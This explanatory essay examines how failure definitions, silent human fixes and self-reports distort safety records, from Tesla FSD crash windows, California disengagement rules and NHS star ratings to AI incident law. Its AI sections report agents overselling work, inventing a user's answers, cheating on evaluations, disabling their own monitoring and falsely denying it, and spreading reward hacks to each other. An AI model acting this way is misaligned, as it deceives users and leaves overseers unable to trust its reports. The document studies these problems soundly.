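A driver using FSD can take over just before a crash, and FSD can also switch itself off. Tesla counts the crash against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's crash-reporting order uses 30 seconds. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA in a letter dated June 16 whether it had evaluated the shorter window (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They argued that dangerous behavior by the system can force a driver to take over moments before a collision. NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter.

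Tesla has given several reasons for the five-second window. In its November 2025 safety report, which Koopman quotes, the company says the window allows for the time drivers need to recognize a hazard and take control. It also says the window captures cases in which the system "aborts on its own shortly before impact", according to *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*. In an earlier report on Autopilot, Tesla presented the same rule as a way to keep the statistics conservative.

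The rule counts more crashes than one that includes only those in which the system was on at the moment of impact, but fewer than NHTSA's rule. Koopman objects that drivers can take much longer than five seconds to respond to an unexpected danger. A driver may also take control eight seconds before impact and still be unable to escape a situation that FSD created, such as being in the wrong lane.

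Thirty seconds isn't clearly the right window for a safety comparison either. NHTSA describes its order as an early-warning mechanism for finding defects, and for that purpose it makes sense to include some crashes the system didn't cause. If a driver switches FSD off to leave a highway and another car runs a red light and hits them 25 seconds later, FSD probably had nothing to do with the crash.

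Counting crashes for 30 seconds after FSD switches off, instead of five, matters only if many happen in the extra 25 seconds. Adjusted for road type, FSD's major-collision rate in Tesla's North American figures is roughly half that of manual driving. If those figures use the five-second window, the longer one would have to nearly double FSD's crash count to erase the difference. That seems unlikely, so the shorter window probably exaggerates FSD's advantage but doesn't account for all of it.

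Tesla could answer the question by publishing the number of crashes under both windows. Outsiders can't work it out because Tesla redacts details of the crash reports it files with NHTSA. The senators point out that NHTSA doesn't require manufacturers to report how many miles their vehicles drive, so it can't calculate a crash rate from the reports.

### California's disengagement reports

For years, the most widely quoted measure of progress in automated driving was the *disengagement*, a switch from automated to human driving during a test. California required manufacturers to report disengagements every year, including those in which the technology detected its own failure or the test driver had to take immediate control for safety.

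The second part left manufacturers a lot of discretion. When a driver grabs the wheel because a cyclist wobbles, nobody knows whether the car would have braked by itself. The manufacturer had to decide whether safety required the takeover, and some manufacturers used simulation to find out what would have happened if the driver had not intervened.

Google's first report, for September 2014 to November 2015, shows how much the failure rate depends on what counts as a failure. Google's cars drove about 424,000 miles in automated mode and had 341 reported disengagements. The technology detected a failure in 272 of them, and the other 69 were takeovers needed for safe operation. When Google replayed those 69 in a simulator, the car made contact with another object in 13. The rate was therefore one failure every 1,200 miles if every reported disengagement counts, one every 6,100 miles if only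 safety takeovers count, and one every 33,000 miles if only simulated contacts count.

Simulation is a sensible way to study a takeover, but the manufacturer builds the simulator and decides how the simulated cyclist behaves. If the cyclist always swerves away in time, fewer takeovers look necessary.

Counting takeovers also penalizes caution. A company that tells its test drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even if its cars drive equally well. Its figures will also improve if its drivers become more relaxed about taking over. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that extrapolating the trend in disengagements is useful for planning but unsuitable for safety claims.

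The rules California adopted in April 2026 abolished the disengagement reports. Manufacturers now report when a test driver takes over because of a "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains this as a malfunction or degradation that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, which accompanied a revised draft in December 2025, says that commenters had asked for the change to avoid burdensome overreporting of routine takeovers unrelated to safety. The department agreed, and later added that disengagement reports had not provided meaningful safety insights.

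The old definition was narrower than the department's final statement suggests. The statement describes the old rule as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but when the department first adopted the definition, it said the wording was meant to keep manufacturers from reporting every routine disengagement. If companies were reporting routine takeovers anyway, some must have read the rule more broadly than others, which is another reason not to compare their figures.

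The new definition settles some cases that the old one left open. If a sensor fails and the driver takes over, the manufacturer must report the takeover and doesn't need to judge what would have happened otherwise. If the driver takes over out of caution while everything is working properly, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it.

Errors of judgment are harder to classify. Suppose every sensor and computer works, but the software misreads a construction zone and heads toward the workers until the driver takes over. Under the old rule, the manufacturer clearly had to report this, because safety required the takeover. Under the new one, the manufacturer must decide whether bad driving by undamaged software is a malfunction. A strict manufacturer might say yes, while a lenient one might say the system worked as designed and needs more training. These errors are among the most important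 for deciding whether a car can do without a safety driver, and the new definition probably gives manufacturers more discretion over them than the old one did.

The department can check the reports against manufacturers' figures on collisions and hard braking. A manufacturer that reports no system failures but a lot of hard braking would have to explain the discrepancy. These figures limit the harm from a lenient reading, but they won't show a takeover in which the driver steers smoothly away from the construction zone.

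### Stitches and pilot errors

The US definition of a recordable workplace injury leaves little room for argument. Employers must record a work injury if it needs medical treatment beyond first aid, and the federal rule lists the treatments that count as first aid. Closing a cut with a butterfly bandage is first aid, for example, but stitches make the injury recordable. A painkiller counts as first aid only at its over-the-counter strength.

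When the line is this clear, an employer can't easily argue about which category an injury belongs in, but it can try to influence the treatment. In 2009 GAO reported that more than a third of the occupational health practitioners it surveyed had been pressured to give workers insufficient treatment so that an injury would stay off the record or look less serious. Similarly, at the server company, a rule that counts only outages of ten minutes or more gives engineers a reason to make a hasty repair and restart a service after nine minutes. This may be good for customers that day, but it may also leave the underlying fault in place.

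Failures can be reclassified even when the definition of a failure stays the same, as happened in US air traffic control. When two aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, the Federal Aviation Administration has to decide whether the controller or the pilot was at fault. In 2008 the US Department of Transportation's inspector general found that managers at the Dallas–Fort Worth radar approach facility had intentionally misclassified 62 controller mistakes as pilot errors or non-events between November 2005 and July 2007. Of these, 52 were operational errors and ten were less serious operational deviations.

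In many of these cases the event was still on record, so a check for missing entries would not have found the problem. The managers had changed the recorded cause, and their facility's error count depended on the cause they chose. An outsider can recheck such a decision using radar data, which shows where the aircraft were, and tapes of what the controller told the pilots. To recheck whether its agent or an engineer caused an outage, a company needs to keep equivalent evidence, including the agent's instructions, its permissions and the commands it ran.

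### What AI companies must report by law

Two laws now define incidents that developers of the most advanced AI models must report. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, calls them critical safety incidents, and the EU's AI Act calls them serious incidents.

| | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of frontier models, the largest and most capable | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk |
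| What counts | Theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury; loss of control that causes death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, with conditions | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment |
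| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay |
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | Since August 2, 2025, with fines possible from August 2, 2026 |

The EU Act also imposes a reporting duty on providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. That duty depends on rules defining which systems are high-risk, and the EU has moved to postpone those rules from August 2026 to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

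SB 53 sets a very high severity cutoff. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The clause on deception has no minimum number of casualties, but it covers only deception that happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

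Lemieux and Abouzeid conclude that nearly all of the 18 incidents they studied appear to fall outside this definition, though they leave the status of any particular incident to lawyers. For example, no person directed the cyberattack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, but the attack is not known to have hurt anyone or caused damage on the scale of $1 billion. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, an agent invented identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. This would not count either, because SB 53's deception clause covers only a model that deceives its own developer.

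The case of the OpenAI model that wrote notes to itself about concealing mistakes is closer to a reportable incident, because it happened during training and not in a test designed to provoke deception. A reporting duty would still depend on whether the notes were meant to subvert OpenAI's controls and showed a material increase in catastrophic risk. The developer judges this first, and if it decides that either condition is not met, it has nothing to report.

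A high cutoff is reasonable because SB 53 reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which needs to hear about disasters and has little use for a report on every agent that misbehaves in a test. But the legal minimum can mislead anyone who treats it as a safety record. A developer could truthfully tell a customer that it had reported no critical safety incidents in 2026, even if its agents had broken into another company's servers.

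The EU's definition is broader because it sets no number of deaths and includes serious harm to property. Lawyers could still argue about whether it covers a break-in that exposed data and took a company weeks to repair. As Lemieux and Abouzeid read them, neither law requires developers to report both the number of test runs and the number that went wrong, as the AI Security Institute did. Readers therefore couldn't calculate a failure rate even from complete reports under both laws.

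### When a new definition is legitimate

Organizations sometimes have good reasons to change a definition. California's old measure did penalize caution, and a company that discovers duplicate entries in its log should remove them. A new definition is easier to trust if the organization sets it in advance, applies it to past data and reports the results alongside those from the old measure.

Setting the definition of a failure in advance prevents people from choosing it to suit the results. In the server company's example, the definition has four parts with two versions each, which makes 16 possible definitions. A team that chooses after reading the log can pick one that puts its agent under the limit and then look for a justification. California handled this well by publishing its proposals, taking comments and holding a hearing before any manufacturer knew what its figures would be under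 the new rules.

Applying the new definition to past data shows how much of a drop in failures comes from the agent and how much from the change in counting. Suppose the server company counted 80 failures last year under the broad definition and counts ten this year under the narrow one, so failures appear to have fallen by 88 percent. If recounting last year's events under the narrow definition gives 11, the real fall is about 9 percent. The company can recount only if it has kept descriptions of the individual events, with their severity, timing and causes, and not just the yearly totals.

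Tesla revised its past crash figures in January 2023 and stopped displaying the old ones. In *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, Goodall (2023) compared the two sets using copies of the originals saved by the Internet Archive. Tesla said it had found duplicate crashes, invalid mileage records and events in which no airbag or other restraint had deployed. The revisions lowered Autopilot's reported crash rate by 3.6 percent on average, although the change in individual quarters ranged from a fall of 10.8 percent to a rise of 12.7 percent.

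Changing the comparison group had a much larger effect. Tesla had previously reported separate rates for people driving with and without active safety features, but then merged the two groups into one category. The table shows crash rates for the first quarter of 2021, per 100 million miles.

| | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 23.9 | 21.6 |
| Manual driving with active safety features | 48.8 | – |
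| Manual driving without them | 102.2 | – |
| All driving without Autopilot | – | 101.6 |

Before the revision, readers could see that Autopilot's crash rate was 51 percent lower than that of manual driving with safety features. After the revision, the only remaining comparison showed a 79 percent difference.

The merged rate is also hard to explain. Teslas turn on automatic emergency braking by default at the start of every drive, so nearly all manual miles should involve some active safety feature, and the merged rate should be close to 48.8. In seven of the 11 quarters with data for both old categories, the merged rate was higher than the rate for either category. Combining two groups can't produce a rate above both, so Tesla must also have changed which crashes or miles it counted. Goodall considers several explanations, including an unusual way of deciding when safety features were active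 and the exclusion of some data, but can't tell which is right. The corrections may all have been justified. But the old figures are gone from Tesla's website, so a reader who saw only the new ones would not know to question them.

California also switched to the new measure without a period in which manufacturers reported both. If a manufacturer reports 200 disengagements in its last year under the old rules and 20 system failures in its first year under the new ones, nobody can tell how much of the drop comes from better driving. A year of overlap would have shown roughly how the two measures relate, at a modest cost to manufacturers that already had the old system in place.

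A definition can meet all three conditions and still be too narrow. If the server company had always counted only outages that cost more than $1 billion, its figures would be consistent from year to year, and its agent's record would show no failures.

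## Silent fixes by people and false success reports by AI systems

A careful supervisor can give an AI system a clean record without falsifying or omitting anything. Suppose the server agent makes a serious error in 2 percent of its plans, and the engineer who reads them corrects 95 percent of those errors before the agent runs anything. The log then shows failures on 0.1 percent of tasks. The engineer's work benefits customers, but if the company ends the reviews because the failure rate is so low, failures will rise twentyfold.

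The log measures the agent and the engineer together:

recorded failure rate = e × (1 − c)

Here e is the agent's error rate and c is the engineer's catch rate. Ending the reviews multiplies failures by 1 / (1 − c). The table applies this to an agent that errs on 2 percent of tasks, under the rule that allows two failures in 1,000.

| Catch rate | Average failures recorded in 1,000 tasks | Chance of passing | Increase in failures when reviews end |
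|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 0.3% | 2 times |
| 80% | 4 | 24% | 5 times |
| 90% | 2 | 68% | 10 times |
| 95% | 1 | 92% | 20 times |
| 99% | 0.2 | 99.9% | 100 times |

In every row, the agent will fail about 20 of every 1,000 tasks once it works alone. The company is more likely to remove a better engineer, and removing a better engineer does more harm.

Differences between supervisors can also reverse a comparison between agents. If an agent errs on 1 percent of tasks and its engineer silently fixes half of the errors, its recorded failure rate is 0.5 percent. If another agent errs on 4 percent of tasks and its engineer silently fixes 95 percent of the errors, its recorded rate is 0.2 percent, less than half that of the better agent.

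Real catch rates can be far below 95 percent. In Anthropic's study, 13.6 percent of testers refused the dangerous command. If a reviewer caught that share of errors, removing the reviewer would raise failures by only about 16 percent. A manager can't tell from a log of failures alone how much the company depends on its reviewer, because an excellent agent and a poor agent with an excellent reviewer could both fail once in 1,000 tasks. The manager could distinguish the two cases by the number of corrections, but only if the corrections were recorded.

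### Extra help while the agent qualifies

When a good record can earn an AI system more autonomy, its team has reasons to correct more of the system's mistakes and record fewer of them. If the system proposes a flawed plan, an engineer can either reject it or edit it and approve the result. Editing is often quicker, and it keeps a rejection out of the statistics.

Under the Cloud Security Alliance's scheme, for instance, a junior agent needs people to accept more than 95 percent of its recommendations. Suppose ten plans in 100 are flawed. If the engineer rejects all ten, the agent falls short with 90 percent, but if the engineer repairs seven and counts those as accepted, it qualifies with 97 percent. The healthcare team in the Alliance's example avoided this problem by counting the proposals that staff approved unchanged. Weber and Taneja's formula also avoids it, as long as engineers log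 their edits as corrections.

A team can also assign more people to review the agent's work during the qualifying period. Suppose one engineer catches 80 percent of the errors, and a second engineer catches 80 percent of what the first one misses. Together they catch 96 percent, which lowers the average number of recorded failures from 4 to 0.8 and raises the agent's chance of passing from 24 to 95 percent. With autonomy worth $200,000, that increase is worth about $143,000 to the team. If the second engineer spends ten minutes on each of the 1,000 plans and costs $100 an hour, the extra review costs about $17,000.

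The penalties in the earlier cost-benefit model have no effect here, because the second engineer has done nothing wrong. A cautious company would put extra reviewers on a new agent anyway. The company errs later, when it removes both engineers and credits the record to the agent alone.

No published study seems to have measured how often teams edit plans to avoid rejections, or add reviewers until an agent qualifies. The case for expecting these practices rests on teams' incentives and on how little effort they take.

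### People behind driverless cars

Automated driving offers better evidence of hidden human work. Tesla's robotaxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, accompanied by human safety monitors. Bloomberg's *Tesla's Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) takes its count from the company's reports to NHTSA. That count leaves out any crashes the monitors prevented.

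Tesla's evidence for FSD has the same problem. Supervised cars had 48 percent fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven ones, after adjustment for road type. By the formula above, if drivers prevented 48 percent of the major collisions that FSD would have had alone, FSD alone would be as dangerous as manual driving. If they prevented 90 percent, it would be about five times as dangerous. The collision figures are good evidence about FSD with an attentive driver, but not about how safe it would be if Tesla let drivers text at the wheel.

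Cars with nobody inside can still get human help. In *remote assistance*, a worker elsewhere sends the car guidance, for example on how to get around an obstacle. In *remote driving*, the worker controls the car directly. Either way, a person may be solving a problem that the automated system could not.

The New York Times reported in November 2023 that Cruise's staff intervened every 2.5 to five miles. Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive at the time, replied that this was how often the cars requested help, and that they resolved many requests themselves before a person looked. He said cars spent 2 to 4 percent of their time under remote assistance. Even a count of interventions therefore needs to define what an intervention is. At one request every five miles, a fleet would ask for help 10,000 times during one of California's 50,000-mile testing phases.

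More recent figures aren't public. In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey wrote to seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, about their remote workers. The resulting report from his office says the use of remote workers was largely unknown to the public before the investigation. Every company refused to disclose how often its cars need help, according to the report, as quoted in Pixel Envy's *Autonomous Car Companies Will Not Tell U.S. Senator*. Tesla was the only one to say its remote workers can drive a car directly.

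Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that its remote staff provide guidance, which the car's software can accept or reject. It described one exception, in which a trained worker can move a stuck car forward at 2 miles per hour, and said nobody had done this outside training. All seven companies claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But a federal investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on that claim, according to a summary from Markey's office. If the software sometimes follows bad advice, the distinction between advising a car and driving it matters less than Waymo suggests.

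Tesla's crash reports show what can happen when remote workers drive. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three cases:

| Date and place | Why the car needed help | What happened under remote control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The automated system would not move forward | The car mounted a curb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph |
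| January 2026, Austin | The safety monitor asked for help with navigation | The car hit a temporary construction barricade at 9 mph |
| May 2026, Houston | The car had stopped on a dead-end road | The car hit a hidden tree stump at 2 mph |

Only the Houston report listed the operator as remote; Tesla's others listed an operator inside the car or left the field blank. The company had also redacted its descriptions of the crashes until May 2026, so the public couldn't see that a remote worker had been driving in the first two. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* found that most of the crashes were not the automated system's fault, so the secrecy had not helped Tesla's reputation much.

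In each of the three events, the automated system needed help and the person who took over remotely then crashed the car. Blaming the remote worker for the crash can leave the system's record clean, even though the car would not have needed a remote driver if the system had handled the situation. Electrek also points out that every remote intervention in the crash reports ended in a collision, as any intervention in a crash report would. The reports therefore don't show how often remote driving goes well. To calculate that, an outsider would need the total number of interventions, which Tesla doesn't disclose.

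The reporting rules have the same gap. NHTSA's order requires a company to report an intervention that leads to a crash meeting the order's criteria, but not one in which a remote worker gets a stuck car moving without a crash. California requires manufacturers to report when a test driver takes over after a relevant system failure, but not when the takeover is precautionary. Markey plans to introduce a bill with reporting requirements for remote assistance. Until a bill like this passes, companies can choose whether to disclose successful remote assistance.

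### What agents write about their own work

The agent also contributes to the server company's log. After each job it writes a summary, and a busy engineer may copy "migration complete, all tests passed" straight into the record. If the summary is false, the engineer unknowingly records a failure as a success.

In 2026, researchers measured how often this happens in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, taken from a public collection called SWE-chat and from their own work. An AI model judged each transcript against written criteria, and a second model challenged every case the first marked as severe. The researchers refined the criteria by reading flagged cases from a random sample of 100 sessions.

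They looked for *overselling*, which means leading a user to think the work is better, more complete or more thoroughly checked than the evidence in the transcript supports. An agent that claims to have run tests it never ran is overselling, even if the code works. Severe cases included invented results and false claims about work that had already gone live.

About 1.8 percent of sessions contained severe overselling. In a separate measurement, 1.9 percent contained a severe case of the agent weakening or skipping a check on its own work without permission. In one session, an agent asked the user 16 questions through a broken tool and received only empty replies. It made up all 16 answers and saved them as the user's decisions in a file that other agents would treat as settled. The user saw these decisions in the agent's summary and asked where the answers had come from.

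At a rate of 1.8 percent, 1,000 sessions would contain about 18 severely misleading accounts. The company's rule depends on the difference between two failures and three. A session isn't the same as a task, and some overselling hides no failure, but a log with this much error can't reliably distinguish two failures from three.

The figures may be too low, because the judge could miss omissions, which are harder to spot than false statements, and the researchers counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone proved it. However, one user accounted for almost half of the severe cases of weakened checks, possibly because that user had set unusually explicit review rules that agents could break. The models also worked on different tasks, so the data can't be used to rank them.

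The problem seems to be worse on long, difficult work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt describes agents that skipped the harder parts of large projects and then presented the work as finished. When Greenblatt asked other AI agents to review the work, they sometimes believed the write-ups, occasionally even when told to look for exactly that kind of cheating. Runs that cheated could get better reviews while achieving less. A company that replaces human reviewers with AI reviewers therefore needs to give the AI reviewers the files and test results as well as the agent's description.

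This is one person's experience, mostly with two Claude models from before mid-2026, on tasks that Greenblatt says are harder and less closely supervised than usual. Greenblatt also gave a 70 percent chance that the behavior would be greatly reduced within a year.

### Asking the agent what it did

When Greenblatt asked agents directly whether they had completed all of their instructions, they typically admitted that they hadn't. This suggests that asking directly is an easy remedy, but the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got less encouraging results. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined cybersecurity tests in which a model must find a hidden string of text within set rules. The paper defined cheating as using a shortcut outside those rules, whether or not the model meant to deceive anyone.

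Every model AISI tested cheated in some runs, at rates from 7.8 percent for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, over 475 runs each (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI used an AI monitor to find the cases and treats the rates as lower bounds.

When AISI asked the models about their behavior afterwards, they didn't consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Constantin writes that most would not admit they had done anything wrong. AISI is more cautious and says that a model often disclosed the action but called it allowed, possibly because it had misunderstood the rules. The effect on the server company's log is the same in both cases, because an agent that sincerely believes a shortcut was allowed will also report a success.

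In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them, after treating routine coding instructions as permission. One of the agents then falsely told its user that it had not done so, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI suggested that the behavior might be "benign" over-persistence, but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) notes that the incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that the company didn't count them among its most severe.

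One false denial can't establish how often agents lie about such things. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue by the evaluation group METR, lists 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone or tried to avoid detection. But METR gathered known cases rather than sampling ordinary use, so its figures can't establish a rate of deception either. The OpenAI case is still a serious warning about how to build a log. If a company asks an agent whether its monitoring is intact and records the answer, a false answer hides the monitoring failure and may also hide later failures that working monitoring would have caught.

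### How often agents cheat

Cheating turns failures into recorded successes. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts at cybersecurity tasks by 22 models. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1 percent without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false.

Earlier audits of similar tests had found far less cheating. One by the US standards agency NIST found it in 0.3 percent of logs. The studies counted different things, but the earlier figures alone would have made the problem look negligible. Kouremetis also told the models not to cheat. The strictest instructions, which warned that cheating meant automatic failure, cut the rate from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Four models cheated more after a warning, and some of the remaining cheating moved to other methods.

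In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often 20 models cheated while completing ordinary tasks as agents. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments, with five repeats of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The table shows eight of the 20 models. The figures for the two Claude models and Grok come from *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

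| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, so a company's choice of model greatly affects how far it can trust a log of successes. The low rates also show that capable agents don't have to cheat often. But each figure is an average over 25 scenarios. A model could reach 4 percent by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the others, or by cheating occasionally in all of them. In the first case, a company whose work resembles that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average suggests. The cheating rates also aren't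 rates of false reporting, because an agent that cheats may still say so in its report.

False success reports can do more damage when agents read each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, using six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and the shared record of their teammates' work was empty, 33 percent cheated. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 percent did. These agents were also more likely to cheat on new problems where the record was empty, at 70 percent compared with 32 percent for agents that had earlier seen an empty record.

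Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labeled as rejected, so the label gave little protection. Vaid designed the experiments to isolate this effect, so the percentages aren't estimates of rates in ordinary workplaces. The results do suggest that an uncorrected false success in a shared record can raise an agent's real failure rate while its recorded rate stays low. A company that finds a false success should keep the entry where its auditors can see it and remove the work itself from what its agents can read.

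### Whether operators will correct reports that help them

Nobody seems to have studied whether companies that use agents correct false success reports less often when those reports help an agent qualify for autonomy, so what follows is reasoning from the incentives.

Suppose the log already shows two failures at task 900, and an engineer finds that a job the agent reported as complete had failed. Correcting the entry means giving up the 61 percent chance of autonomy calculated earlier. Leaving it alone takes no effort, and if someone discovers the error later, the engineer can say that the agent's report was wrong.

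The engineer can avoid this decision by not checking the agent's work. An engineer who reads "migration complete" and never opens the database hasn't concealed anything. Managers would have trouble punishing the omission, because the agent was meant to save engineers' time.

Some incentives favor finding and reporting failures. If the team has to repair the damage from a botched migration, it benefits from finding the fault early. Developers lose customers when their agents misreport work, and rankings such as Gray Swan's let customers compare them. OpenAI published its agent's false denial, which made the company look worse, although no formal grant of autonomy depended on the disclosure.

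These pressures are strongest for failures that somebody would notice anyway. Greenblatt expects commercial pressure to fix easily noticed overselling fairly quickly, but doubts it will be enough for work that is hard to check. If that is right, a team will correct a false report about a website that went down, but not one about a backup that nobody has tried to restore.

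## What happened when exemption from inspection was the reward

Governments rewarded good records with lighter checking long before companies considered it for AI agents. England has tried it with hospitals and schools, the United States with factories and other worksites, and bank regulators in many countries with the largest banks. In Harrington's theory of lighter inspection, an inspector produces the record, but in three of these four programs, the organization that stood to gain from the record produced most of it.

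### Star ratings for English hospitals

From 2001 to 2005, the government gave each hospital trust in England (a body that runs one or more public hospitals) a yearly score of zero to three stars. The score depended mainly on a few key targets, most of them for waiting times, and partly on a longer list of indicators. The ratings included ambulance services from 2002. Trusts with three stars received *earned autonomy*, or less detailed oversight by central government. Trusts with no stars faced public shaming. The health secretary called the first 12 such hospitals the "dirty dozen", and six of their chief executives lost their jobs, as Bevan and Hamblin report in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* (2009).

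Much of the data came from the trusts themselves. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) found that nobody audited it systematically and calls this gap the "audit hole".

The reported improvements were large. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had been waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10, 16 and 22 percent of those on the waiting list had been waiting that long.

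Ambulance services had to reach 75 percent of possibly life-threatening (category A) calls within eight minutes. Three English services met this target in the year before star ratings began, and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. Wales adopted the same target, and Scotland and Northern Ireland did so later, but all three consistently reached fewer than 60 percent of these calls in time.

Patient surveys suggest that part of the improvement in emergency departments was real. The share of patients who said they had spent less than four hours there rose from 69 percent in 2002–03 to 77 percent in 2004–05, but the official figure for 2004–05 was 96 percent. Some patients may have misremembered or started counting at a different moment than the hospital did, but it is hard to explain the whole 19-point gap that way.

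Bevan and Hood list several tactics that hospitals used. Some brought in extra staff and canceled operations while the government was measuring waiting times, much as a company might add a second reviewer while its agent is qualifying for more autonomy. Some kept patients in ambulances outside until the emergency department could see them within four hours. To meet a separate target for moving patients to a bed within 12 hours, hospitals put trolleys in hallways and counted them as beds.

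About a third of English ambulance services had "corrected" response times so that calls answered just after eight minutes appeared to meet the target. Inspectors estimated that these corrections raised a service's performance by at most 6 percent, while performance had improved by up to 20 percent since 1999. On these figures, most of the improvement at the best-performing services was real.

That estimate covers only changes to the recorded times. Bevan and Hamblin worry more about the definition of category A, which each service could interpret for itself. Some services put fewer than 10 percent of their emergency calls in this category and others more than 50 percent. Staff at many services alleged that colleagues downgraded calls they couldn't reach in time, although inspectors found hard evidence of this at only one.

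The practice continued after it was exposed. A 2006 audit found that six of the 31 services had recorded response times inaccurately, and some had changed a call's category after the job to fit the time achieved. In Wiltshire, control room staff altered the times of nearly 700 calls between April 2005 and July 2006. Inspectors had named that service as one of the worst offenders up to three years earlier, and its leadership had changed at least twice since.

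Other evidence suggests that trusts neglected work that targets didn't cover. Ambulance services had no target for reaching less urgent calls within eight minutes, and they hardly improved at it. One large hospital met its target for new eye patients by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years, even though the hospital's figures for new patients could have been accurate.

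It is unclear how common deliberate misreporting was. In 2002 the Audit Commission, a public audit body, made spot checks at 41 trusts and found reporting errors at 19 and evidence of deliberate misreporting at three. It is even less clear how much earned autonomy contributed, because the same star ratings also determined which chief executives might be fired. By 2001, some trusts had also been improperly adjusting their waiting lists for around three years, so they had started before the first star ratings.

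### Mid Staffordshire and foundation status

Hospitals could also apply to become foundation trusts, a status that gave them more financial and managerial independence. Mid Staffordshire, a trust in central England, received it in 2008. Between 2005 and 2009, many of its patients suffered appalling care.

The trust had already gained a three-star rating in 2003 and lost it a year later, according to the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013). A timeline in The Independent lists its 2004 rating as zero stars and shows its death rate rising to 27 percent above the national average between 2003 and 2008. In 2007 the board concluded that no clinically significant problems were causing the high death rate.

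Robert Francis, the lawyer who led the inquiry, mostly blamed the board for failing to listen to patients or correct known problems. HFMA's *The Francis report* says he attributed this failure partly to the board's focus on national targets for access to care. XpertHR's *Mid Staffordshire public inquiry* similarly reports the finding that the board lost sight of patients while it pursued financial stability and foundation status.

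The trust mainly neglected what the reward didn't measure. Oversight also failed, since the health department and the regional health authority had both examined the trust before it applied. Local scrutiny committees had found no systemic failings either. According to Patient Safety Learning, the truth came out partly through the mortality figures but mainly because a determined group of patients and relatives kept complaining. This one scandal doesn't show how often the pursuit of foundation status harmed patients elsewhere.

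England has since returned to the idea. The government's ten-year health plan of July 2025 promised earned autonomy for services that perform well and a revived form of foundation status. That September, the health service began publishing league tables of trusts. As safeguards, the scores include surveys of patients and staff, and a separate regulator still inspects hospitals. But trusts still supply their own waiting-time figures, so the gap in auditing will remain unless someone outside the trusts checks them regularly.

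### Worksites excused from routine inspection

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has run the Voluntary Protection Programs since 1982. A worksite that joins is exempt from routine inspections, though OSHA still inspects it after a death, a serious injury or a complaint. To qualify, a site needs a thorough safety system and injury rates below its industry's average. The employer keeps the injury log and reports its rates every year. OSHA visits each site before admitting it and revisits sites in the top tier, called Star, every three to five years.

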